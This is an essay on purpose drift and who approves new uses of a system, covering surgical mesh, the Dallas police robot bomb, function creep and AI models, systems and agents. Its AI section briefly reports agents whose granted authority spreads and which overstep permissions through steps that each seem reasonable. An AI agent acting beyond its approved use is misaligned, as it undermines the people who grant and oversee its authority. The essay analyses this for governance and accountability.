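# Purpose drift: who approves it when a system built for one task is turned to a harmful one

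## What purpose drift means and why approval is the question

Purpose drift happens when people use a system for something other than what its makers built it for, or what someone with authority over it approved. It can take decades of small steps or only minutes, as when Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman in 2016. Examples come from medicine, policing, war and the handling of personal data, and more recently from artificial intelligence (AI).

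Surgical mesh is a simple example of purpose drift that doesn't involve computing. Mesh is a thin screen, usually made of plastic, that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue. They have used it to repair hernias since the 1950s. *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011), a safety review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes how its use then changed. In the 1970s gynecologists began using hernia mesh to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which weakened tissue lets the bladder, uterus or rectum bulge into the vagina. They implanted it through a cut in the abdomen. In the 1990s surgeons also began implanting it through the vagina. At first they trimmed the sheets to shape themselves. Manufacturers responded to the demand with meshes designed for prolapse, and later with kits that included insertion tools.

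The vaginal operation injured many women. The FDA pooled 110 studies of 11,785 patients and reported that the mesh eroded within twelve months of surgery in about 10 percent of them. More than half of the women with erosion from the common non-absorbable mesh needed an operation to remove it, and some needed two or three more. The agency linked three deaths between 2008 and 2010 to the placement of the mesh, two from perforated bowels and one from a hemorrhage. It found no conclusive evidence that mesh placed this way gave better results than ordinary repair without mesh. Courthouse News reported that women filed tens of thousands of lawsuits against the manufacturers. The FDA moved mesh for this operation into its high-risk class in 2016. In April 2019 it ordered the two companies still selling the mesh to stop, according to its *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants*.

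### Approval covers a system and a use together

Most surgical mesh stayed on the market. When the FDA consulted on the 2016 change, thirteen commenters asked it to reclassify mesh for other conditions, including hernias, and eight wanted a ban, recall or suspension of all mesh. The agency declined in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016), and its order covered only mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina. For mesh placed through the abdomen to treat the same condition, the FDA's *Pelvic Organ Prolapse (POP)* describes safety and effectiveness as "well established", with a median erosion rate of 4 percent within 23 months. The two erosion rates come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. After the 2019 order, the president of an association of gynecological surgeons reminded colleagues in Cleveland Clinic's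 *FDA Recalls Transvaginal Mesh for Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* that "the mesh itself is not defective".

That remark is correct, because an approval is a judgment about a system in a particular use. The evidence for it comes from particular conditions, such as a certain part of the body, certain patients and a certain way of inserting the device. If those conditions change, the evidence may no longer apply, so a safe system can become dangerous even though nobody has altered any of its parts. Engineers build the same idea into a safety case, which can be checked only if the context of use is stated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context".

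Mesh is an imperfect example of purpose drift because the later kits had new shapes and anchors, but the surgeons who started the practice cut up ordinary hernia products.

Surgical mesh reached the market for vaginal use with so little testing because US law lets a company sell a moderate-risk device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA looked mainly at strength and material safety, using bench or animal tests, and typically did not rely on clinical data. From 1992 on, it cleared more than a hundred applications for mesh that listed prolapse as a use, all under the general class for surgical mesh. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces the pelvic products to a single sling, and that sling to Mersilene, a polyester mesh that its maker had developed for hernias and that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor.

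Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, took the 77 surgical meshes of every kind that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced the claims of similarity behind them to 400 older devices. Of those, 97 percent descended from six meshes on sale before 1976, when US law did not yet require makers to prove that a device was safe or that it worked. Mersilene alone had 183 descendants. A new mesh usually resembled a product only four or five years older, but its full ancestry went back about seven generations. At each step, a reviewer compared the new mesh with the one before it. The procedure did not require anyone to check whether the first mesh was suitable for the new place in the body, and even for hernias the first mesh had never gone through a real safety review.

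### Much repurposing is useful

Using things for purposes their makers didn't have in mind can be useful. Abdominal prolapse repair began as the vaginal kind did, with surgeons borrowing a hernia product, and it became an accepted treatment. Graphics processing units now train AI models, but engineers originally designed them for computer graphics, as Bengio and colleagues note. A rule against new uses would have blocked both. Only harmful repurposing needs explaining and preventing, but it can look like useful repurposing at the start.

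The FDA required the last two manufacturers of vaginal mesh to keep following the patients already in their studies. At 36 months, the FDA reported, women with mesh had done about as well, in both effectiveness and safety, as women who had repairs without it. The agency kept its position because mesh adds risks of its own, including erosion. Its advisers had said in February 2019 that mesh should be more effective than ordinary repair and as safe, so equal effectiveness was not enough. For a permanent implant that surgeons cannot always remove completely, that standard seems reasonable to me, whether the product is the first of its kind or a later imitation. But it is a choice about who bears the burden of proof, and the data alone do not settle it. Boston Scientific, one of the two companies, said the 2019 order would "severely limit treatment options".

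### Three questions

Arguments about purpose drift tend to mix up three separate questions: what makes a use new, who may authorize it, and how it is reviewed.

Using hernia mesh to treat prolapse is clearly a new use. Switching from abdominal to vaginal surgery for prolapse is much less obviously new, because the condition and the mesh stay the same and only the surgical route changes, yet this was the step that caused the harm. The name of a use is therefore a poor guide to whether it is new. A better test is whether the conditions behind the original evidence still hold, but whoever applies it has to know what those conditions were.

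Surgeons, manufacturers and the FDA each had a part in approving the new use of mesh. Surgeons chose it for their patients, manufacturers sold it for prolapse, and the FDA cleared it. Each could assume that one of the others had checked it carefully. Patients should also have had a say, but in 2011 the FDA was still advising women who did not know whether they had received mesh to ask at their next check-up.

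Reviews differ in what evidence someone looks at, and when. A review can be a test of how much force a mesh withstands before it bursts, or a trial that follows women for three years. The FDA began ordering manufacturers of vaginal mesh to conduct follow-up studies in January 2012, about twenty years after it first cleared mesh for prolapse.

An official with the authority to approve a new use may sign off without any real review, or an expert may review it carefully without the authority to allow it.

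### The terms for AI, and who does what

The same questions apply to AI, but asking them requires distinguishing a model from a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found the definitions of both terms unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how a computer calculates with them. A system is one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. For instance, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

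Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior by training it further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Sun and colleagues treat rewriting the standing instructions that a system feeds to its model, or connecting a new database, as changes to the system only. Either kind of change can shift what the system is used for. The use can also shift when somebody gives an unchanged model and system a different job. This is the closest parallel to the hernia sheets, and probably the hardest shift to notice, because there is no technical change to record.

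An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, then run or retrain. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them or make users adopt a fix.

An AI agent is a system in which a model acts through tools such as email, code execution or payments, often with little supervision. Its permissions (what it can technically read, change or do) may be wider than the use anyone approved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how authority that a user grants for one purpose spreads into other activities because nobody renews, narrows or revokes it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that overstep while trying to do a good job, through steps that each seem reasonable but together amount to a violation.

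The developer trains the model. The supplier, which may be the developer or another company that has built a product on the model, provides the finished system. The customer, such as a hospital or a police department, acquires the system, and the operator is the person who uses it on a given day. Suppliers usually set a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that binds customers by contract.

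Responsibility is hard to place because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and a harm may be difficult to trace to any one design choice. Courts have begun to assign responsibility case by case. In a Chinese dispute that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts of the system around the model had drawn out the behavior. Knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows how the model performed in testing, and the operator, who knows what it is doing now, and the two may never be in contact.

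### When there is no first approval

Mesh had a stated first use, and so does a narrow AI system, such as one that plays chess or ranks search results. General-purpose AI, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents, does not. Its developers release it for many tasks at once, including drafting letters, writing code and answering medical questions, so there may be no first approval to compare a new use with.

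A general-purpose model can still drift, even if it is marketed as able to do anything. When a supplier releases a model for general use, it has not ruled a task out, but that does not mean anyone has examined the system for that task. Testing before release cannot cover every task, because the possible uses are too many and too varied for anyone to design tests that anticipate every failure. Good test scores also don't reliably carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite medical research covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. And because a small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a given model is used for.

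Drift in a general-purpose model has to be judged against a purpose set further down the supply chain, often by the customer. Suppose a hospital approves such a model for summarizing patients' notes, after its doctors have checked a few hundred summaries. Six months later, nurses on a busy ward start asking it which patients to see first. The model is the same, and the supplier's usage policy may well allow both tasks, but the hospital approved only the first. Anyone who wants to show that will need to find where the hospital wrote it down.

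## The 2016 Dallas robot killing and the argument that the tool does not matter

On the evening of July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. At about 9 p.m., as the march was ending, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, began shooting at police officers. He killed five of them and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. Police followed a trail of his blood into El Centro College and cornered him on the second floor, around the corner of a hallway. Hours later they killed him with a bomb delivered by a robot. Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune (2016) knew of no earlier case in which American police had killed someone with a robot.

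### How the police made the plan

According to *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a book about the attack, the SWAT team had at least partly contained Johnson by about 10 p.m. The officers had little protection because his rifle bullets went through the drywall. A negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked to him from about 30 feet away. Johnson asked how many officers he had killed, said he wanted to kill more and claimed to have planted bombs. When Gordon offered him a chance to speak to television crews, Johnson said the talking was over.

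After about two hours of this, the police chief, David Brown, told the SWAT team to think of a creative way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in his line of fire. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* reports that the team had a plan by the time Brown returned from briefing the press. Brown later said that they had improvised it in 15 to 20 minutes. Gordon, who kept Johnson talking while his colleagues prepared, counts four hours of negotiation in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026). If both men are right, the 15 to 20 minutes cover only the time spent devising the plan, and well over an hour may have passed before the police carried it out.

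The idea came from Jeremy Borchardt, one of the team's explosives specialists, and Thompson describes the options Borchardt rejected first. Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting, and many of the officers had not brought masks. Firing heavy rifles through the wall would have meant guessing where he was, in a building the police were not sure they had emptied. One of the team's robots could hold a shotgun, but it moved slowly and Johnson would probably have disabled it first. Then Borchardt thought of a robot that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had lent the team a couple of months earlier. He had been using it to place small charges against doors so that officers did not have to stand there.

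Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first. The team normally measured explosives in grams, and Borchardt wanted a pound. Hertel feared that the blast would injure the officers. If they withdrew far enough to be safe and the bomb failed, Johnson might get away and kill more people. Borchardt replied that the department's general orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified. An officer who had lost his pistol in a fight could kill a man with a rock, he said, and he asked how this was different. Hertel gave way and told the team to consult an explosives expert about the amount and the safe distance.

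Brown made the final decision. "I approved it," he told CNN, in an interview that Time reported. He had asked how much explosive the team planned to use and told them not to bring the building down. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) quotes him as saying that this "was the extent of my guidance". The robot carried about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive.

That night's review of the plan was serious in parts. Hertel raised real objections, and someone was to call an expert. But the known objections and Brown's instructions all concerned the size and reliability of the explosion. Borchardt's comparison with the rock was the only discussion of whether a bomb robot should become a weapon at all. Much like the FDA's "substantial equivalence" for surgical mesh, the comparison relies on one similarity between the new thing and an accepted one, here that both can lawfully kill,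 and leaves out how they differ.

It is unclear which robot the police used. Brown said it was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, made by a Northrop Grumman subsidiary and bought by the department in 2008 for $151,000. The Washington Times (2016) called it an F-5, a different Remotec model. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* (2016) cites screenshots from the department's records that date the robot's arrival to May 2016. That date fits the ATF loan better than the purchase. If the police used a borrowed robot, its owner arguably also had a say in how it was used.

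### What the written rules covered

The Dallas Police Department's *Use of Force Team Overview* (2014), a briefing for a public safety committee, reproduces the department's order on deadly force as it stood two and a half years before the attack. Officers could use deadly force only to protect themselves or someone else from imminent death or serious injury, and only as a last resort. They had to try reasonable alternatives first "if time and opportunities permit". The order prohibited using deadly force to protect property and did not mention robots or explosives.

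A companion order on lesser force is much more specific about equipment. It lists pepper spray, electronic weapons and "departmentally authorized" batons, and sets out how much resistance justifies each. It defines deadly force only by its result, as force that will cause death or serious injury. Both orders leave the means of deadly force open, but neither contains the rule Borchardt relied on, that any available weapon will do. That rule may have been in another order.

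The department's training material for the robot, which MuckRock obtained, consisted of seven slides from April 2003 and did not mention using it as a weapon. According to CNN, the robot's maker, Remotec, offered mounts for a modified shotgun, gas canisters and launchers, so it had clearly imagined an armed robot of some kind. Manufacturers of bomb-disposal robots told The Intercept (2016) that they had never heard of anyone turning one into a lethal weapon, although one acknowledged that it could be done. *Robot Bomb Used to Kill Dallas Suspect Appears to Be First Time* (Jacobo, 2016) cites an ATF source who said that people had practiced the method but never used it. Some people in the field had therefore thought about this use, but there is no sign that anyone in Dallas had approved or forbidden it in advance.

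### What the grand jury decided

Dallas prosecutors bring every police shooting before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies criminal charges. In January 2018 the grand jury declined to charge the officers who killed Johnson. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported that little was still known about how the police had decided to use the robot.

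The grand jury's decision settled whether anyone would stand trial for Johnson's death. The grand jury's role did not include deciding whether Dallas police should use a robot this way again, in what circumstances, or with whose approval, and no other body considered those questions in public. Criminal guilt and police policy are separate issues, since an officer can be innocent of any crime in doing something that his department would be unwise to adopt as a method. They are easy to confuse because both seem to be about whether the police did wrong.

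Outsiders could hardly judge the matter. The district attorney returned the evidence to the police, KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* reported, and ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiation stayed secret. The city had refused journalists' requests, saying the investigation was still open. In October 2018, after the investigation had ended, the television station WFAA requested the whole file, and the city resisted again. The Texas attorney general sided with the station, but it received most of the material only in the first half of 2021 (WFAA, 2021). For nearly five years, the public had depended largely on Brown's account. Brown said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file when he wrote his memoir.

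### The "any tool" argument

Brown said that he would use "any tool at my disposal" to save an officer's life, and that the decision had not been an ethical dilemma for him, as Miami Herald's *Dallas chief ‘would use any tool at my disposal’* reported. Others gave the thought a more legal form. David Klinger, a criminologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, said in Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* that the law does not distinguish between ways of delivering deadly force. If an officer could have shot Johnson, then an officer could have killed him by other means. The argument has three premises:

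1. Johnson posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
2. The law allows police to use deadly force against a person who poses such a threat.
3. What has to be lawful is the use of deadly force, whatever instrument delivers it.

It follows that the police could lawfully kill Johnson with the robot. Some of the people most worried about armed robots accept this. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Jacobo that the choice of weapon "does not change the constitutional calculus". Ryan Calo, a law professor who specializes in robotics, saw no new legal issue either, according to Fortune (2016). He thought the killing unsettled people because they expect police to kill with firearms, and that dropping an anvil on Johnson would have unsettled them just as much.

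#### Was the threat imminent?

Brown believed that Johnson might charge at any second and kill more officers before they could stop him. But Johnson was cornered and had been talking for hours, and the police had time to invent a plan, argue about it and set it up. Some critics said the police should have waited as long as it took. The officers told WFAA that they had ruled out waiting because Johnson could have rushed them in the narrow hallway. Gordon, who had listened to him longest, still thinks Johnson had come to die and meant to kill others as well.

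The officers have the stronger argument, because a man who has just killed five people and can shoot through the walls around him is an imminent threat even while he is talking. But some of the danger depended on where the police chose to stand. Borchardt had earlier urged his colleagues to move back behind the concrete walls of a stairwell. When Hertel heard the bomb plan, he wanted to stay close so that Johnson could not break out.

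The law on how much of this history counts has since changed. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Texas considered only whether the officer was in danger at the moment he used force. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). An officer outside Houston had jumped onto the doorsill of a moving car and shot the driver about two seconds later, and the lower courts had refused to consider anything before those two seconds. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the circumstances, with no time limit. Under that standard, a court reviewing the Dallas killing would consider the five deaths and the failed negotiation, which favor the police, as well as the alternatives the police rejected. The justices did not decide how to treat danger that officers helped create, and a ruling on whether the police should have stood back would depend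 on that.

#### Is a remote operator in danger?

Two Supreme Court cases support the second premise. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) allows deadly force against a suspect who threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) requires force to be "objectively reasonable", judged from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene rather than with hindsight.

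Elizabeth Joh, who teaches law at the University of California, Davis, doubts in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that these standards carry over to robots. She points out that courts defer to the police because officers must make split-second decisions while afraid for their lives. Someone steering a robot from a distance may be in no danger and may have plenty of time. Her article is mainly about future machines with some autonomy, and she stresses that the Dallas robot was improvised and remote-controlled, but this part of her objection applies to any robot that keeps its operator at a safe distance.

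The objection has little force against the Dallas decision. *Garner* covers threats to other people, so the operator's safety does not matter, and the officers in that hallway were in danger. The objection would be much stronger if everybody could stay out of range and only the machine were at risk. The suspect would then be threatening only property, and Dallas's order forbids killing to protect property. A robot that removes officers from danger therefore weakens the usual justification for killing, at least where no bystander is at risk.

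Robots also give police nonlethal options. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) reports that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used one later in 2016 to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. A CNN interviewer asked Brown whether the robot in Dallas could have delivered gas instead. Brown declined to debate it with critics who had been safely elsewhere. The question was fair, and Thompson's account of the missing masks and the fear that Johnson would come out firing answers it far better than Brown did.

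#### Does the instrument change anything?

The third premise describes the legal test correctly. Neither *Garner* nor *Graham* lists permitted weapons. But the test depends on the facts, and the choice of tool can change those facts.

The choice of tool affects who else may get hurt. An article on War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argued that robots are merely tools and praised the police for choosing a precise method that posed the least risk to their own side. Yet the officers had rejected rifle fire through the walls partly because they did not know who was still in the building, and they still did not know when they set off the bomb. Brown said afterwards that two students had been hiding there all night. The bomb did not hurt them, and a charge close to its target may well be safer than bullets fired blind, but judging that requires comparing the specific weapons.

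The choice of tool also affects the chance to surrender. Dallas's mayor said that the police had offered Johnson a safe way out and warned him that they would otherwise "take you down". That warning did not mention the robot. According to WFAA, Johnson had been told that it was carrying a phone, and someone who expects a phone has no reason to think that this is his last chance to give up. A police sniper does not announce his shot either, and Johnson would have fired at the robot had he known what it carried. But that risk to the robot gives police a reason to conceal what is coming, whereas the Supreme Court in *Barnes* lists warnings among the facts that bear on whether force was reasonable. In Dallas, the missing warning probably would not have changed the legal result, because Johnson had refused offers for hours, but it might in a standoff that had lasted only twenty minutes.

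#### What the argument leaves out

If all three premises hold, killing Johnson with the robot was lawful that night. It does not follow that a police department may start using bomb robots as weapons without anyone's further approval, and defenders of the "any tool" slogan conflate the two claims. To reach the wider conclusion, they would need a fourth premise, that a department needs no approval for a weapon so long as each use of it is lawful. Dallas did not follow that principle even for batons. Departments choose, test and restrict their equipment because some tools lead to more mistakes, or tempt officers to use more force, even though the law on force is the same for all of them.

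Borchardt's rock example leaves out this difference. Nobody worries that an officer who once killed with a rock in desperation will start carrying rocks, but a police department keeps its robot and can use it the same way in the next standoff.

### Would police use it more often?

Critics worried less about the killing of Johnson than about later cases. The ACLU accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations. It mainly feared overuse as robots get cheaper and make deadly force easier and less risky for the police.

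An American soldier told P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology, about a very similar killing in Iraq in the mid-2000s, carried out with a much cheaper robot. Singer described it in his book *Wired for War* (2009) and again after Dallas, in an article that intuitivefred888 (2016) reposted in *First robot to kill a civilian?*. The soldier's unit had a MARCBOT, a small camera robot costing about $8,000, which they used to inspect suspected car bombs. When an armed insurgent holed up in an alley, they fixed a mine to the robot, drove it down the alley and killed him. The story rests on one soldier's word, but it closely matches Dallas. In both cases, the people on the spot improvised, using a robot meant to keep people away from bombs to kill an armed man in a confined space.

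The soldiers' example shows that the idea was available before 2016, but it is a poor precedent for the police. Under the laws of war, soldiers may attack an enemy fighter without first showing that he is about to kill someone. Joh, who predicts that military robots will enter policing, stresses that police do not have this permission.

The next known American case after Dallas came in June 2018, when the Maine State Police surrounded Michael Grendell's house in the small town of Dixmont. Bangor Daily News (2018) reconstructed the standoff largely from police reports. Grendell had shot at a friend's truck and house without hurting anyone, and the friend had called the police because he thought Grendell was having a mental health crisis and needed help. Early the next morning, officers drove an armored vehicle up to the house and broke a window. Grendell then fired at them on and off for about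 four hours. The police sent in a robot with an explosive to bring down a wall so that they could see him. He shot the robot, but they set off the charge anyway, and the whole house collapsed. Grendell climbed out of the wreckage and picked up a rifle, and officers shot him in the face and body, but he survived.

Grendell's lawsuit accused the police of using too much explosive and causing more damage than they had intended, Bangor Daily News (2019) reported. Hertel had feared the same error in Dallas. Grendell sought $120 million and settled for $400,000, the most that Maine law allows in such a case, according to Bangor Daily News (2022). The settlement did not resolve whether the police should have used the robot at all.

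These cases give the ACLU's prediction mixed support. The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas, ‘Killer Robots’* (2023) concluded that the feared spread had mostly not happened, and Isaacs and colleagues also called robot force rare. The newspaper attributed this partly to cost, since few departments want to blow up a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. That explanation is weaker than it looks, because the Dallas robot suffered only minor damage to its arm and still worked. The critics were more accurate about the type of case than about the number. Grendell was shooting at the police and was certainly dangerous, but he had killed nobody, he was probably ill, and the police wanted only to see into his house. The second known use of the method was therefore already quite different from the emergency that had excused the first.

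### Emergency authority

Nobody could have expected Brown to convene the city council at midnight. He headed the department, more of his officers might have died while he waited, and his own rules required alternatives only as far as time allowed. Emergency authority lets the person in charge act before the usual review, on the understanding that the review will still happen afterward.

Several of Brown's supporters saw it that way. William Bratton, then New York's police commissioner, approved of the decision and told an interviewer that, as the first of its kind, it "deserves to be reviewed" in a very public way. Currie Myers, a retired Kansas sheriff, thought using the robot was reasonable and told The Texas Tribune that departments now needed new guidelines. Joh gave the reason when she told the Associated Press that extreme emergencies should not define what police may do in ordinary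 situations.

Emergency approval of a new use should therefore cover one incident and then lapse. Before a second use, someone other than the people who improvised the first should decide whether to allow it, and under what conditions. This would stop a department from treating the first decision as standing permission. It would add little danger, because a chief who faced another attacker like Johnson could still give emergency approval.

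Joh describes the usual pattern with police technology as "use first, regulate later". Her example is body cameras, which many departments bought before they had detailed rules for using them. She proposes that the federal government, when it gives departments money for robots, require them to have specific guidelines before arming one with deadly force. The requirement would not cover a department that paid for its own robot. Isaacs and colleagues want the rules on the use of force rethought for robots, and a few cities, including San Francisco, have since put the question to elected officials.

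The bomb robot remained available in Dallas. Within days of the killing, Brown said he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Seven years later, under a different chief, a police spokesperson told the Dallas Observer that Texas law allowed the department to keep the option. She described using the robot to talk to suspects, calm standoffs and enter places that were not yet safe for officers.

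## Purpose, gradual expansion, sudden reuse and misuse

Dallas police have given their bomb robot everyday jobs other than bomb disposal, and few people would object to those uses. We can't tell when such a machine is being used outside its purpose unless we know what that purpose was. People look for it in at least four places: the designer's intentions, the maker's documents, the buyer's approval and users' ordinary practice.

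### What fixes a purpose

Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about function, meaning what an artifact is for as opposed to everything else it can do. Karen Neander thinks the designer's intention determines the function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, the designer only has to select the object for an effect they believe or hope it will have. But a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe also selects an object for an effect. The shoe then immediately gets a new function, and no deliberate use can be improper if every deliberate user counts as a designer.

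*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) starts from use plans, which are series of considered actions, including handling objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, someone puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and so on. Designers work out such a plan and pass it on to users, and an object has a function only within a plan that someone has good reason to think will work. Use is proper when it follows a plan that society has institutionalized, typically because recognized designers made and communicated it. People sometimes open paint cans with a screwdriver, but that plan is not institutionalized. Proper use can still fail because designers make mistakes, and improvised use can work very well.

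Houkes and Vermaas's best example is aspirin. People take a high dose occasionally for pain, or a low dose every day to prevent blood clots. These are different plans for using the same tablet, and each needs its own evidence. Judging each plan separately suits approval better than asking what aspirin "is for", but plans can be hard to tell apart. Houkes and Vermaas suggest comparing goals and actions, but admit that this does not settle every case. Dipping a tea bag in a cup and leaving it in a pot are different actions, but it is unclear whether the difference is important. Philosophy does not provide a threshold for when a use counts as a new plan, so legal definitions of intended purpose have to set one.

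Beth Preston, another philosopher, gives intentions a much smaller role. According to the encyclopedia, she holds that a proper function comes from history. A plate's proper function is to hold food, because earlier plates did this well and people therefore keep making them. When someone puts a plate under a potted plant, that use is only a "system function", the part the plate happens to play in a current arrangement. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* describes a market version proposed by Parsons and Carlson, in which a thing's proper function is whatever its recent predecessors did that met a need in the marketplace and so kept it in production.

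By either standard, prolapse repair became a proper function of surgical mesh once manufacturers were selling kits for it. This accurately describes what happened, but it offers patients no protection, since strong sales do not show that a product is safe or even that it works. Fertility talismans, for example, do not work, but people have kept making them for centuries.

### The bomb robot under each account

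The designer's intention is the hardest of the four to determine. Remotec acquired the Andros technology in 1986 and entered the American bomb-disposal market in the 1990s, according to Peraton Remotec's *Keeping danger at a distance*. The engineers' intentions in 1986 matter little to a police department that bought a newer model 22 years later.

The maker's documents describe more than bomb disposal. In April 2018 Remotec sent a price list for its F6B robot to the sheriff of Dona Ana County, New Mexico, whose office attached it to its *"Sole Source" Procurement Justification*. The robot cost $127,000, a shotgun for it $1,844, a mount for dispensing gas $3,122, and a "charge dropper" $525. In its 2026 catalogue, Peraton Remotec explains that the robot uses the charge dropper to set down an explosive, then retreats as far as 330 feet before the operator detonates the explosive.

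Those movements are close to what the Dallas team did, but bomb squads normally place charges to destroy a device or open a door, not to kill someone. Houkes and Vermaas count plans with different goals as different plans, so the Dallas killing was a new use even though the hardware and most of the actions were in the maker's repertoire.

A manufacturer can also widen its own list of intended uses. In a 2023 catalogue, Peraton Remotec offered a lighter robot, the SR1, for tasks "from reconnaissance and negotiation to forced entry and apprehension". A supplier has good reason to describe its product broadly, so its documents do little to limit customers who want to use it for more.

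The New Mexico form shows how little a buyer may write down about a robot's purpose. Under "intended application", the bomb squad wrote that squads and military units around the world use the robot, with tools for explosives, hazardous materials and "SWAT operations". This answer describes robots of this type in general, and "SWAT operations" could cover anything from delivering a phone to firing a shotgun. The order is more specific. The squad left out the shotgun and the gas mount, and bought a device for setting off charges from a distance. But leaving out the shotgun does not rule out adding one later, and the squad already owned about $60,000 worth of compatible tools that the form does not itemize.

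Meanwhile, users had been experimenting with new uses themselves. Helmick's *M26 Air-Taser to Andros Mark VI-A Project* describes a police project in Chandler, Arizona, to attach a Taser to an Andros robot the department had bought in 1999. A guide to robots from Lexipol (2024), a company that writes policies and training for police, lists Tasers and tear gas launchers as ordinary options. Such practice shows where a system's use is heading, but it cannot be the standard for what is allowed, because any use would then become legitimate through repetition.

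The buyer's account of a system's purpose is therefore the standard for judging whether a use was approved. In this sense, the purpose is the use plan that someone with authority over the system examined and allowed, including the goal, the people affected and the conditions of use. The maker's documents help show what anyone tested, and ordinary practice shows how the system is used now. But many buyers, apparently including Dallas, never approved a plan this specific. In that case, a startling new use needs a first approval, and the fact that it violated no earlier one does not justify it.

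### Koops's definition of function creep

Writers on data protection call one kind of purpose drift "function creep". In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, writes that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep before anyone had analyzed the concept. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

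*Data-processing systems* include police databases, phone records and AI models. Surgical mesh is not one, and a remote-controlled robot is one only under a loose definition.

*Proper activity* means what the system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The definition therefore depends on an account of purpose like those above, so people who disagree about the purpose will disagree about whether creep has occurred.

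*Transformative* means that the change has to be one of kind. A contact-tracing database becomes a different kind of database if detectives start searching it, but not if it simply covers twice as many people. Koops argues that such a change looks like more of the same while it is happening.

The transformation happens imperceptibly, even though the change itself may be entirely public. Markus Naarttijärvi, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Swedish surveillance law, gives an example in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In the 1960s, collecting data about phone calls meant noting which numbers someone had dialed from a landline. It now means following a mobile phone's location from minute to minute. Swedish lawmakers nevertheless kept repeating, almost word for word, the old judgment that such data were much less sensitive than the content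 of calls.

Koops calls the change "therewith contestable." Nobody acknowledged it, so nobody has argued about it yet. Koops does not say that the new use is wrong, and people may decide to keep it after debating it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner had described part of this in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) as reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. The course wiki entry *function creep* connects his idea to a study by Dahl and Sætnan (2009) of forensic DNA databases in Britain and Norway. Officials widened the databases in the name of security, which put pressure on the presumption of innocence and revealed to some people family ties they had not known about. Winner adds a motive that Koops's definition leaves out, which is that officials start to see problems a database could solve once it exists.

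In an earlier draft, Koops asks why people call one expansion creep and another innovation. He answers that creep involves a change of kind that its promoters have not sufficiently acknowledged, and so have not opened to discussion. On this view, the label depends partly on how people introduced the change. If a government announced the same expansion and let parliament debate it, the expansion would no longer be function creep, however much harm it did. Showing that a new use is not function creep therefore does not show that it is acceptable.

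Arif Kornweitz makes a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. He argues that companies build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can repurpose them, and that the word "creep" makes this normal practice sound like an accident. For example, an employer may install a system to control who enters a building, then use it to track attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz is right that this is common, but that does not make the distinction between approved and unapproved uses useless. If designers expect customers to find new uses, customers need a rule for when to stop and ask even more.

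Kornweitz's hardest case concerns the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for American informants, though Palantir had no access to the personal data. Koops's definition cannot cover this case because the system's activity had not changed. That seems a fair limit on the concept, but anyone approving a system should still ask what outsiders will believe it can do.

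### Expansion, leaps, misuse and dual use

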